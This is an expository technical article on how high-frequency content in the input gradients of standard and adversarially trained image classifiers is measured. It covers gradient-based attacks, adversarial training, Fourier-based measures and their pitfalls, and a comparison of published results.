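# High-frequency content in the input gradients of standard and adversarially trained image classifiers

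## Input gradients, spatial frequency and adversarial training

An image classifier takes an image, stored as an array of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. Its input gradient is the derivative of one of those scores, or of the training loss, with respect to every pixel value. The gradient has the same shape as the image, so it can be displayed as a picture, and its appearance depends heavily on how the network was trained. The gradient of a standard network, trained only on unaltered images, usually looks like fine-grained static in which the object is hard to make out. The gradient of a robust network, which here means one trained on images that an attack has altered to raise the loss, is usually smoother and follows the object. Researchers often describe this as a difference in spatial frequency, because the standard network's gradient contains more rapid variation from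 pixel to pixel. Interest in this difference comes largely from adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that a person can't see the change, although the classifier now gives a wrong label. The most common attacks use the input gradient to construct those changes.

### The gradient as a local linear model

Write x for the image, with its pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, y for the correct label, L(x, y) for the loss and g for the gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation δ,

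L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · δ,

where the dot product g · δ multiplies each gradient entry by the matching entry of δ and adds up the results. This is the first-order approximation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same expansion to class scores. Near a given image they replaced the network with a linear function, and they read the size of each weight as the influence of that pixel. One backward pass through the network supplies all the weights, one per pixel and colour channel.

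Suppose a three-pixel image has the loss gradient (2, −1, 0.5). Brightening the first pixel raises the loss, brightening the second lowers it, and the third has the smallest effect. The perturbation (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) changes the loss by about 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. Flipping the signs of its last two entries makes every term positive, so the loss changes by about 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. This is seven times as much, although each pixel still changes by only 0.1.

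With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the class scores. Each class's weight is its predicted probability, with one subtracted for the correct class. When a classifier is right and nearly certain, all these weights are close to zero, so the loss gradient can be tiny while the score gradients remain large.

### From the gradient to an attack

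An attack needs a limit on how much it may change the image, because otherwise it could replace the image with a different one. This limit is the perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), and it caps the size of the perturbation δ as measured by a chosen norm. Under the L-infinity norm, the size of δ is its largest absolute entry, so each pixel value may change by up to ε independently of the others. Under the L2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a large change to one pixel value leaves less of the budget for the others.

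The norm decides which perturbation raises the linear approximation most. With an L-infinity budget, each pixel value should move the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry's sign, which is how the example above reached 0.35. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

With an L2 budget, the best perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length ε. For the three-pixel gradient and ε = 0.1, this is roughly (0.087, −0.044, 0.022), which raises the loss by about 0.23.

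Goodfellow and colleagues tied the L-infinity budget to the precision of digital images. Images stored with eight bits per value discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes below that size. Classifiers often don't, because many tiny changes add up. If an image has n values and the average gradient entry has magnitude m, a sign perturbation of size ε changes the loss by about ε·m·n. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the change is about 96m. Random noise of the same size changes the loss far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all gradient entries have similar magnitude, the typical change is under 2m.

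The linear approximation at x gets worse as the image moves away from x. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes the usual remedy, which is to take a small sign step, recompute the gradient at the new image and step again, clipping every pixel value back to within ε of the original after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attack increases the loss. "Projected" means returned to the nearest permitted image. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. They did not rule out isolated, hard-to-find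 perturbations with much higher loss.

### Adversarial training

The same attack can supply training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on gradient-sign examples, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then put the whole aim into one formula. With θ for the network's weights,

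minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. In practice, each training step takes a batch of images, runs a few iterations of PGD on them, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed copies. Because the network keeps changing, the attack has to be run again at every step.

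"Robust" is a relative term here. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks with full access to the model. This was a large advance at the time, but the network still misclassified more than half of the images.

To first order, the inner maximum under an L-infinity budget of ε is the ordinary loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries. Adversarial training therefore penalizes the size of the gradient. The formula contains no term for spatial frequency, so if robust networks have smoother gradients, the smoothness needs another explanation.

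Budgets in current use are small. *Frame the adversary* (2026) runs its comparison attacks at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, whose photographs are usually cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, and at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, allow 16/255 on ImageNet for attacks that must carry over to a network the attacker has never seen. L2 budgets look larger because the L2 norm combines the changes to all pixel values. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, train with an L2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on a subset of ImageNet. Spread evenly, these budgets change each pixel value by about 4.6/255 and 2/255. An attack may also concentrate the change, and a budget of 1 is enough to take one colour value of one pixel from fully dark to fully bright. Two networks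 described as "robust at epsilon" under different norms have therefore trained against rather different perturbations.

### Spatial frequency

A grey image that brightens slowly from left to right is a low-frequency pattern, because neighbouring pixels are almost equal and the change from dark to light takes the full width of the image. A black-and-white checkerboard whose squares are single pixels has the highest spatial frequency that the pixel grid can represent, since nothing can alternate faster than once per pixel. According to Krishnamachari and colleagues, low frequencies in photographs carry overall structure and shape, while high frequencies carry local detail such as edges.

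A frequency transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. It turns n pixel values into n coefficients, each giving the amount of one pattern, and the inverse transform restores the pixels exactly. In linear algebra, this is a change of basis. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) uses the discrete cosine transform, whose patterns are sampled cosines. Three pixels require three patterns, and the gradient (2, −1, 0.5) from the earlier example breaks down as follows.

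| Pattern | Its values on the three pixels | Coefficient of the gradient | Coefficient squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.750 |
| Slow change | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 1.06 | 1.125 |
| Alternation | 0.41, −0.82, 0.41 | 1.84 | 3.375 |

The squares add up to 5.25, and so do the squares of the original entries (4 + 1 + 0.25). A transform with this property preserves energy, the sum of squares, so we can measure what share of a gradient's energy lies at each frequency. Here 64% is in the alternating pattern.

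The discrete Fourier transform decomposes the image into complex waves instead, so each coefficient has a phase as well as a size, and the squared size is its power. This transform treats the image as if it repeated, which puts the bright right edge of the ramp next to the dark left edge of the next copy. The jump in brightness adds some high-frequency content. The cosine transform avoids the jump because it in effect mirrors the image at its borders.

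Krishnamachari and colleagues proved that, when the Fourier transform is unitary, meaning that it preserves energy in this way, the transform of the input gradient is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. The three-pixel table shows the same relationship for the cosine transform, where adding 0.1 of the alternating pattern to the image raises the loss by about 0.184, a tenth of that pattern's coefficient. A gradient's spectrum therefore lists how strongly the loss responds, to first order, to each wave added to the image. Krishnamachari and colleagues' measure of Fourier-sensitivity and the other spectral scores all start from this list.

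Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. For example, the cosine transform of two pixels consists of their sum (the low frequency) and their difference (the high frequency), each divided by √2. If the two values have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95, the sum carries 97.5% of the variance and the difference 2.5%. If the values are independent, the sum and difference each carry half. More generally, noise drawn independently and with equal variance for each pixel has, on average, the same power in every coefficient of any energy-preserving transform.

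An image with its energy spread evenly over all frequency coefficients still looks rough. In two dimensions, only a quarter of the coefficients lie in the lower half of the frequency range both horizontally and vertically, so three quarters of the energy of independent pixel noise lies outside that block. Such noise has far more high-frequency content than a photograph, even though its energy is not concentrated at high frequencies. A gradient that looks like static could have an even spectrum or one weighted towards high frequencies, and a viewer can't tell which by eye.

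An attack built from the gradient can also have a different spectrum from the gradient itself. Maiya and colleagues note that taking signs moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. For example, a slow sine wave reduced to its signs becomes a square wave, whose sharp edges put about 19% of its energy above its fundamental frequency. An L2 step only rescales the gradient, so it keeps the proportions of the spectrum.

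### Two meanings of a "noisy" gradient

Writers call gradients noisy in two senses. A gradient can be rough, meaning that its entries vary erratically from pixel to pixel, or unstable, meaning that the whole map changes when the input image changes slightly. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) linked the two senses in *SmoothGrad*, a method that averages the gradients of many copies of an image with random noise added. They suggested that gradient maps might look noisy because the derivatives fluctuate sharply as the image changes, but they presented this as a conjecture and asked for further evidence. Later writing often takes the link for granted. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes what such averaging removes as "unstable, high-frequency fluctuations", and Jiang and Chen define a noisy gradient as one that shifts under small perturbations, then in the next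 sentence call the gradients of standard models "noisy, high-frequency".

Roughness describes how the entries of one gradient are arranged in space, while instability describes how the gradient differs between two nearby images, which to first order depends on second derivatives. A linear classifier's gradient can be rough without being unstable. The gradient of its score is its weight vector, which is the same at every image, so if the weights form a checkerboard, the gradient is as rough as possible but perfectly stable. Goodfellow and colleagues give a similar real example, a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its weights fix the sign pattern of the loss gradient for every image, except that the signs reverse depending on the label. The pattern looks meaningless to a person, but adding it to the images at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

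Conversely, an input gradient can be spatially smooth at every image and still change sharply between nearby images. Let u be a smooth ramp pattern of length 1, and let the score be sin(100 u · x). The gradient is 100 cos(100 u · x) u, which is a smooth ramp wherever it is not zero. But moving the image by π/100 along u, an L2 distance of about 0.03, reverses the gradient's direction, even though nobody could tell the two images apart.

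Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, reduces the effect of instability but would leave the linear classifier's checkerboard unchanged. Smilkov and colleagues suggested two separate remedies for future work. One was a training penalty on the size of the partial derivatives, to make the class score vary more smoothly with the image. The other was a penalty on differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels, to make the map more spatially coherent. Jiang and Chen's local gradient consistency, an average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and those at slightly perturbed copies, measures stability and not spatial frequency.

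Both kinds of noise are more than display defects. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) points out that many attacks use the raw gradient, so a method that smooths away gradients in the background may hide a real sensitivity there.

The gradient's size is separate from both its frequency content and the similarity between neighbouring gradients. Multiplying the gradient by ten at every image leaves each frequency's share of the energy and the cosine similarity between neighbouring gradients unchanged, but it increases tenfold the first-order change in the loss that an attacker can get from a given budget. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses "noisier" to describe variation in the gradient's average size from one batch of images to the next, which is another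 separate property.

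## How the frequency content of a gradient is measured

To measure the frequency content of a gradient, a researcher chooses a quantity to differentiate, computes its gradient with respect to the input pixels, decides how to handle the three colour channels, applies a frequency transform, groups the coefficients by frequency, combines the results from many images, and summarizes them as a curve or a single number. Published measurements differ at almost every step. Some differences only rescale the result, but others can change which of two networks appears to have more high-frequency content.

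### From the classifier to a gradient map

Krishnamachari and colleagues differentiate the cross-entropy loss, while Maiya and colleagues differentiate the largest class score. The two gradients can have different spectra for the same image. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the class-score gradients, and the weights add up to zero because the predicted probabilities add up to one. A term shared by every class score therefore cancels out of the loss gradient but remains in the gradient of any single score. For example, if every score contains the same checkerboard term, adding a checkerboard to the image raises all the scores equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The gradient of the largest score would then look rough even though the roughness has no effect on the classification.

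Studies also differ in where they measure the gradient. Maiya and colleagues differentiate with respect to the perturbation δ during a PGD attack and call the result a perturbation gradient. The network's input is x + δ, so by the chain rule this is the ordinary input gradient at the attacked image. Krishnamachari and colleagues measure the gradient at unperturbed validation images. The two measurements could differ if a network's gradient changes between nearby inputs.

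Backpropagation gives the gradient as one number per pixel and channel, in units that depend on the preprocessing. Many networks first subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, which is about 0.23 for ImageNet pixels on a 0-to-1 scale. The derivative with respect to the rescaled pixel is then 0.23 times the derivative with respect to the original one. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant doesn't change how its energy divides between frequencies, but it changes any score that depends on the gradient's size.

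The spectrum also has to be computed from the signed gradient. Saliency maps made for display often show the absolute value instead, which can change the frequency content. For example, a checkerboard of +1 and −1 has the highest representable frequency, but its absolute value is 1 everywhere, which puts all of the energy at frequency zero.

Krishnamachari and colleagues average the three colour channels before the transform. Adding the same pattern w to all three channels changes the loss by three times the dot product of w with the averaged gradient, so the average describes the network's response to grey patterns. Averaging can remove colour patterns. For example, a gradient of +1 in red, −1 in green and 0 in blue averages to zero. Transforming each channel separately and then averaging the magnitudes keeps these patterns.

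### The basis trick and Parseval's theorem

Write the frequency transform as a matrix F and the image's coefficients as X = Fx. The transform is unitary if its conjugate transpose F* reverses it, so that F*F = I and x = F*X. Now change the coefficients by a small amount dX. The pixels change by F*dX, and to first order the loss changes by the inner product of the gradient g with that change:

dL = ⟨g, F* dX⟩ = ⟨F g, dX⟩.

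The second equality holds because moving a matrix from one side of an inner product to the other replaces it with its conjugate transpose. The gradient with respect to X is defined as the vector whose inner product with dX gives dL, so it is Fg, the transform of the ordinary input gradient.

Krishnamachari and colleagues use the term "basis trick" for computing the gradient with respect to the pixels in one backward pass, then transforming it to get the gradient with respect to the Fourier coefficients. This avoids rebuilding the network to accept Fourier coefficients as input. They prove that for an invertible linear change of basis, the trick works if and only if the transform is unitary, so it also works for the cosine transform and suitable wavelet transforms. It fails for a transform that doubles the input, X = 2x. If g is the gradient with respect to x, the gradient with respect to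 X is g/2, because changing X by one unit changes x by half a unit, but applying the transform to g gives 2g.

Fourier coefficients are complex, and for a real-valued image they come in mirrored pairs of equal magnitude. Adding a real wave to the image changes both coefficients in a pair. If G is the gradient's coefficient at a given frequency, its magnitude determines how much a wave of that frequency can raise the loss, and its phase determines where the wave's crests must fall to achieve this. A wave of unit energy in the best position raises the loss at a rate of √2·|G|, while one shifted from there by a quarter of a cycle has no first-order effect. A power spectrum records only the magnitudes, so it omits the positions of the crests.

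A unitary transform also preserves total energy, which is Parseval's theorem:

‖Fg‖² = ⟨Fg, Fg⟩ = ⟨g, F*F g⟩ = ‖g‖².

A frequency band's share of the gradient's energy indicates how effective an attack restricted to that band can be. If the perturbation may contain only frequencies from the band and its L2 norm may not exceed ε, the best choice is the part of the gradient that lies in the band, rescaled to length ε. To first order, this raises the loss by ε·‖g‖·√s, where g is the gradient and s is the band's share of its energy. A band with a quarter of the energy therefore gives half the gain of an unrestricted attack, and a band with only 1% still gives a tenth.

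Software often omits the scaling factor that makes the Fourier transform unitary, which makes every coefficient N times too large for an image of N × N pixels. This factor of N cancels when a measure is a fraction of the total energy, but not when a score uses logarithms.

### From a grid of coefficients to one curve

The transform of an N × N gradient is also an N × N grid. Researchers reduce it to a curve by placing frequency zero at the centre and grouping the coefficients into rings. Krishnamachari and colleagues round each coefficient's distance from the centre to the nearest whole number k, which is roughly the number of cycles of the wave that fit across the image. The largest circle that fits inside the grid has radius N/2. The corners are N/√2 from the centre, and there the wave alternates from pixel to pixel in both directions.

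Outer rings contain more coefficients than inner ones, so summing the energy in each ring gives a different curve from averaging it. Ring 1 has 8 coefficients, and ring k has about 2πk until it reaches the edge of the grid, so ring 79 of a 224 × 224 image has about 500. Independent pixel noise (white noise) has an even spectrum, so its ring means are flat, but its ring sums rise in proportion to the radius. About 61% of the noise's energy lies beyond half the corner radius, while the ring means add up to about the same total on each side of that point. A gradient whose power per coefficient falls as 1/k has flat ring sums and falling ring means.

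Both measures are valid. Ring sums give the energy available in a band, which is the quantity in the attack formula above. Ring means give the loss's typical response to a single wave in the band. A reader who mistakes a curve of sums for a curve of means may wrongly take its rise as evidence that the network favours high frequencies.

Researchers must also decide whether to include the corners and the centre of the spectrum. About 21% of the coefficients lie in the corners, outside the largest circle that fits in the spectrum, and they include the finest patterns. The centre holds a single coefficient, the average of the gradient, which describes the response to brightening the whole image. Leaving it out raises every other coefficient's share of the energy. In the three-pixel example, leaving out the constant pattern raises the alternating pattern's share from 64% to 75%. In a profile of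 ring means, the centre's single coefficient has as much weight as a ring of 500 coefficients.

### Averaging over images

Each gradient is computed for one image, so describing a network requires an average over many images. A researcher can average the power spectra of the separate gradients, or average the signed gradients and then compute the power spectrum of the result. If G is a gradient's Fourier coefficient at a given frequency, the mean of |G|² over the images equals the squared magnitude of the mean of G plus the variance of G. Averaging the signed gradients first reduces the variance term to 1/B of its size for B independent images.

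Averaging gradients before computing a spectrum, instead of averaging their individual spectra, can reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose 90% of one network's gradient energy is fine detail that varies independently from image to image, and the other 10% is a smooth pattern common to all images. Averaging the spectra of the gradients at 200 images gives a high-frequency share of 90%. Averaging the 200 gradients first, with their signs kept, cuts the energy of the fine detail by a factor of 200, and the share falls to about 4%. A second network, whose gradient is the same at every image and has half its energy in fine detail, scores 50% under both procedures. It therefore ranks below the first network when the spectra are averaged and well above it when the gradients are averaged.

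The signed average emphasises patterns fixed to the pixel grid, because they keep the same phase from one image to the next. Structure that follows objects tends to cancel, since the objects appear in different places. A signed average is a reasonable way to look for a direction that works against many images at once, but it describes the typical single gradient poorly.

Averaging spectra over images also requires choosing how much weight to give each image. If one gradient has energy 1, of which 90% is high-frequency, and another has energy 99, of which 10% is high-frequency, the average of the two shares is 50%, but the high-frequency share of their pooled energy is 10.8%. For loss gradients, the pooled figure depends mainly on images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about, because confident correct predictions have tiny loss gradients.

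### Four measures in use

**Fourier-sensitivity**, from Krishnamachari and colleagues, is a curve of energy shares. For each image they compute the gradient of the loss, average its colour channels, apply the unitary Fourier transform and square the magnitudes. The value for ring k is

P_k = (energy in ring k) / (energy in all rings from 1 outwards).

They leave out frequency zero and average the curves over images, 1,000 per dataset in their experiments. Each image's shares add up to one before averaging, so every image counts equally, regardless of the size of its gradient. They also define a variant that leaves out the corners.

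The **high-frequency ratio** of Jiang and Chen is a single number built from logarithms. They apply the transform to a gradient already averaged over a batch of images, take S = log(1 + |G|) at each coefficient, and average S over each ring to get a profile P(r). The ratio is

R_HF = (sum of P(r) over r > r_max/2) / (sum of P(r) over all r),

where r_max is the highest resolvable frequency. It is a share of log-magnitude, not of energy, as they say themselves. Their reason for the logarithm is that strong low frequencies would otherwise mask the high-frequency signal.

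The **power/frequency slope** comes from *Saliency Strikes Back*, a paper on explanation methods by Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024). They take the Fourier transform of a gradient or an attribution map (an image that scores each pixel's importance to the decision). Despite the measure's name, they use the amplitude of each coefficient, not its power. They average the amplitude spectra of 1,000 images, and the mean amplitude around each ring forms a curve they call the Fourier signature. The measure is the slope of the line that best fits this curve. A more steeply negative slope means less high-frequency content.

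The **averaged cosine transform** of Maiya and colleagues produces a picture rather than a number. They apply an energy-preserving cosine transform to the gradient of the largest class score, taken under an L-infinity PGD attack, and average the results over a dataset's validation images. They do not mention taking magnitudes before averaging. Cosine coefficients can be negative, so if they averaged the signed values, the cancellation described above applies here too. They display the average with histogram equalisation, which reassigns brightness by rank to use the full range from dark to light. The picture shows which frequencies are stronger, but a twofold difference can look the same as a two-hundredfold one.

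### How gradient size gets into the score

An example with four rings shows how much the measures can differ. Each ring has the same number of coefficients, so sums and means give the same shares, and all coefficients within a ring have the same magnitude. The midpoint lies between the second and third rings. The last column is based on a line fitted to the magnitudes themselves, with the rings at frequencies 1 to 4.

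| Magnitudes, low to high frequency | Energy above the midpoint | Share of log(1 + magnitude) above the midpoint | Slope of magnitude against frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 10, 1, 1 | 0.02% | 0.165 | −30.6 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.025 | −0.306 |
| 10,000, 1,000, 100, 100 | 0.02% | 0.364 | −3,060 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

For the gradient in the first row, the energy measure gives (1² + 1²) / (100² + 10² + 1² + 1²) = 2/10,102, or about 0.02%, and the logarithmic measure gives 1.386/8.399, or about 16.5%. The logarithmic result is about 800 times larger, although both measures give 50% for the flat gradient.

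Taking the logarithm makes changes in small high-frequency magnitudes easier to see. If we double the two high-frequency magnitudes of the first gradient from 1 to 2, the log score rises from 0.165 to 0.239, while the energy share rises only from 0.02% to 0.08%, which is too small a change to notice on a plot.

The drawback is that the log score depends on the gradient's size. The first three rows differ only in scale, but dividing the first gradient by 100 lowers its log score from 0.165 to 0.025. For very small magnitudes, log(1 + m) is almost equal to m, so the score approaches the plain amplitude share, which is 2/112, or 0.018. For very large magnitudes, the logarithms become nearly equal and the score approaches one half. Using an unnormalised Fourier transform on a 224 × 224 image would multiply all the magnitudes by 224, which alone would raise the first row's score to 0.379.

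Jiang and Chen describe no step that normalises the gradients, either where they introduce the ratio or in Section F, where they define it, though their released code could contain one. If it doesn't, the ratio depends on the gradient's overall size as well as the shape of its spectrum. This would probably bias the ratio downward for robust networks, because adversarial training penalises large gradients, and shrinking a gradient whose magnitudes fall with frequency lowers its ratio. A robust network could then score lower than a standard one even if their spectra had the same shape. Gradient size has no effect on the ratio when the spectrum is flat, and in the four-ring setting it can't raise the ratio above one half when magnitudes fall with frequency.

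Dividing every gradient by its L2 norm before taking logarithms would keep the gradient's overall scale from affecting the score. The score would still depend on the choice of norm, because scaling a gradient to an L2 norm of 1 and scaling it to a peak of 1 give different results after the logarithm, but every network's gradients would be normalized in the same way.

The slope can have a similar problem in the opposite direction. When the gradient shrinks by a factor of 100, a line fitted to raw amplitudes becomes 100 times flatter, as the first two rows show. A flatter slope counts as more high-frequency content. A line fitted to the logarithm of the amplitude would have the same slope in all first three rows, because rescaling only shifts the line up or down. Muzellec and colleagues mention neither a logarithm nor a rescaling of the maps when they define the slope, so anyone who reuses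 it should state whether each axis is linear or logarithmic.

Discarding the gradient's magnitude also loses information. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) compare the input gradients of two robust networks by subtracting one frequency map from the other. They report that their method reduces the overall gradient magnitude, most strongly at low frequencies. If the low frequencies lost a larger fraction of their energy than the rest, a measure of each frequency's share of the total energy would show a shift towards high frequencies, even though the network had become less sensitive overall. It is therefore best to report the gradient's norm alongside its spectrum.

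### Cutoffs and image resolution

A "high-frequency share" needs a cutoff, and there is no standard one. For a training penalty, Krishnamachari and colleagues divide the radius of the largest circle that fits in the spectrum into thirds, so high frequencies begin at ring N/3. By that definition, about 65% of the energy of white noise (independent noise in each pixel) is high-frequency. Jiang and Chen cut at half of r_max and use ring means, which gives white noise a score of 0.5 if the profile stops at r_max. If r_max is the circle's radius but the profile continues into the corners, white noise scores about 0.65. A network's score means little without this reference, so it is always worth calculating what white noise would score.

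Maiya and colleagues instead number the 64 patterns of an 8 × 8 cosine transform in zigzag order, from coarse to fine, and count 0 to 32 as low frequency and 33 to 63 as high. In the standard zigzag order, the finest vertical stripes are number 28 and the finest horizontal stripes are number 35, so equally fine stripes would count as low or high frequency depending on their direction. This affects only the labels "low" and "high", not the full set of coefficients.

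A cutoff set as a fraction of the maximum frequency corresponds to different levels of detail at different image resolutions. The finest stripes possible on a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image have 16 cycles across the picture, while those on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image have 112. A pattern the size of an animal's ear could therefore fall in the upper half of the frequency range on CIFAR-10 and near the bottom on ImageNet. Comparisons across datasets should give frequencies in cycles per image as well as in fractions of the maximum.

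The same problem can arise within a single dataset. Jiang and Chen list an input size of 299 × 299 for Inception-v3 and 224 × 224 for their other ImageNet target models. A cutoff at half the maximum frequency along one axis would be about 75 cycles per image for Inception-v3 and 56 for the rest. They also enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 for some networks. A gradient with respect to the enlarged image can contain frequencies that no change to the original 32 × 32 image could produce. Backpropagating through the enlargement to the original pixels removes those frequencies, so the two gradients have different spectra even though the classifier is the same.

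### The spectrum of a finished perturbation as a proxy

Some researchers take the Fourier transform of a finished adversarial perturbation instead of the gradient. Huang and colleagues generate perturbations with 20 steps of PGD, using L-infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They average the magnitudes of the Fourier transforms over images and colour channels, then scale each network's spectrum to run from 0 to 1. This is a sensible way to study an attack, but it is only a proxy for measuring the gradient, because the attack combines gradients from many points along its path and alters them.

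With an L2 budget, the spectrum of an adversarial perturbation can be a close proxy for that of the gradient, because each attack step only rescales the gradient. Krishnamachari and colleagues used L2 attacks with a budget of 3 and found that the perturbations' power spectra closely resembled each network's Fourier-sensitivity. This agreement does not carry over to L-infinity attacks, where each step takes the sign of the gradient.

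Taking the sign of a smooth gradient adds high frequencies, as it did for the sine wave earlier, because the sign jumps where the gradient passes gradually through zero. By a standard result, if two neighbouring entries are normally distributed with mean zero and correlation ρ, their signs have correlation (2/π)·arcsin ρ. A correlation of 0.95 becomes 0.80, which raises the share of energy in the high frequency of the two-pixel transform (the difference between the pixels) from 2.5% to about 10%.

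The formula also shows that taking signs can reduce the high-frequency share. When neighbouring entries have a correlation of −0.95, they nearly always alternate in sign. Their signs have a correlation of −0.80, so the high-frequency share falls slightly. The signs of independent entries are also independent. In this model, taking signs moves any spectrum towards that of white noise, so a comparison based on sign perturbations would tend to understate the difference between a smooth gradient and a rough one.

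The sign step also gives every pixel the same weight, however small its gradient was, which can have an even larger effect on the spectrum. Suppose the gradient is +1 on the quarter of the image that contains the object and random noise of ±0.01 everywhere else. The noise has about 0.03% of the gradient's energy before the sign step and 75% after it. For a robust network whose gradient concentrates on the object, the perturbation's spectrum could come mostly from background values that contributed almost nothing to the attack.

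Maiya and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that the transform of their perturbation gradient is proportional to the transform of the perturbation. This is true for a single L2 step on the same quantity at the same point, but not for the L-infinity attacks used for their main figures, because those attacks take the sign of the gradient.

Other steps of the attack also affect the perturbation's frequency content. Clipping to the budget and to the valid range of pixel values is another nonlinear operation. If PGD starts from random noise, some of that noise can remain in pixels that the attack never moved to the edge of the budget. The budget also determines the perturbation's size almost entirely. An L-infinity perturbation that uses the whole budget at all n values has energy n·ε² regardless of the gradient's size, so this proxy can't be used to compare gradient sizes.

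### What to state when reporting a measurement

- The quantity differentiated, and whether the images were clean or under attack.
- The input resolution, the pixel scaling and the treatment of colour channels.
- The transform, its normalisation, and any rescaling of the gradient beforehand.
- Whether the profile uses energy, amplitude or log-magnitude, and ring sums or ring means.
- The treatment of frequency zero and the corners, the cutoff in cycles per image, and the axes of any fitted line.
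- The number of images, how much each one counts, and whether averaging came before or after the transform.
- The average gradient norm, and the score that white noise would get from the same procedure.
- For a perturbation used as a proxy, the norm, budget, number of steps, step size and starting point of the attack.

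## What comparisons of trained networks show

Researchers first compared standard and robust gradients by looking at them. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) credit Ross and Doshi-Velez, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) and others with observing that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks look clearer when displayed as images. According to Kim and colleagues, these earlier researchers took this as evidence that adversarial training teaches a network features that people would recognise.

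Kim and colleagues doubted that a gradient resembling the object shows how the network made its decision. Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, two older methods for explaining a network's decisions, alter the gradient calculation and produce sharp images of the object. Later work proved that these methods partly reconstruct the input image, and that this reconstruction is unrelated to the decision. A gradient that looks like a dog is therefore weak evidence that the network recognised the dog by its shape. Pictures also don't show the size of the gradient, because display software usually rescales each map to fill the range from dark to light.

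Kim and colleagues ran two tests that did not rely on visual inspection. In one, they attacked networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, using L2 attacks because these preserve the gradient's direction. They passed each adversarial image through an encoder and decoder trained to reproduce ordinary images from the same dataset, then measured the distance between the image and its reconstruction. Adversarial images made on robust networks were closer to their reconstructions than those made on standard ones, and larger perturbation budgets during training brought them closer still. Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training keeps gradients near the set of natural images. However, decoders tend to lose fine detail, so the distance may partly reflect high-frequency content.

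In the other test, they replaced the CIFAR-10 pixels that the gradient ranked most important with a constant value, retrained a classifier on the altered images and recorded how much accuracy it lost. They also ran the reverse test, replacing the lowest-ranked pixels. Gradients from networks trained against stronger attacks generally ranked the pixels better, except for the plain gradient of L2-trained networks in the reverse test. The clearer pictures therefore carry some information about which pixels matter, but neither test measures spatial frequency.

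### High-frequency ratios of twelve ImageNet networks

Jiang and Chen measured their high-frequency ratio and local gradient consistency for twelve networks, using 200 ImageNet images. Most of the networks are convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. ViT-B and Swin-B are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them with one another. The robust networks are named after the researchers who published them.

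| Network | Training | High-frequency ratio | Local gradient consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Standard | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | Standard | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16 | Standard | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| CLIP | Matching images to captions | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| DenseNet-121 | Standard | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Inception-v3 | Standard | 0.39 | 0.81 |
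| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Salman (ResNet-50) | Adversarial | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Engstrom (ResNet-50) | Adversarial | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Mo (ViT-B) | Adversarial | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The eight standard networks average 0.48 and the three robust ones 0.28. The groups don't overlap, but ViT-B/16 scores only 0.02 above Salman's network and Inception-v3 only 0.04 above it, so a fourth robust network could easily score as high as some standard ones. If training had no bearing on the ratio, the three robust networks would have a 1 in 165 chance of getting the three lowest scores of the eleven. However, that calculation treats the networks as independent, and two of the robust ones share an architecture and a training method.

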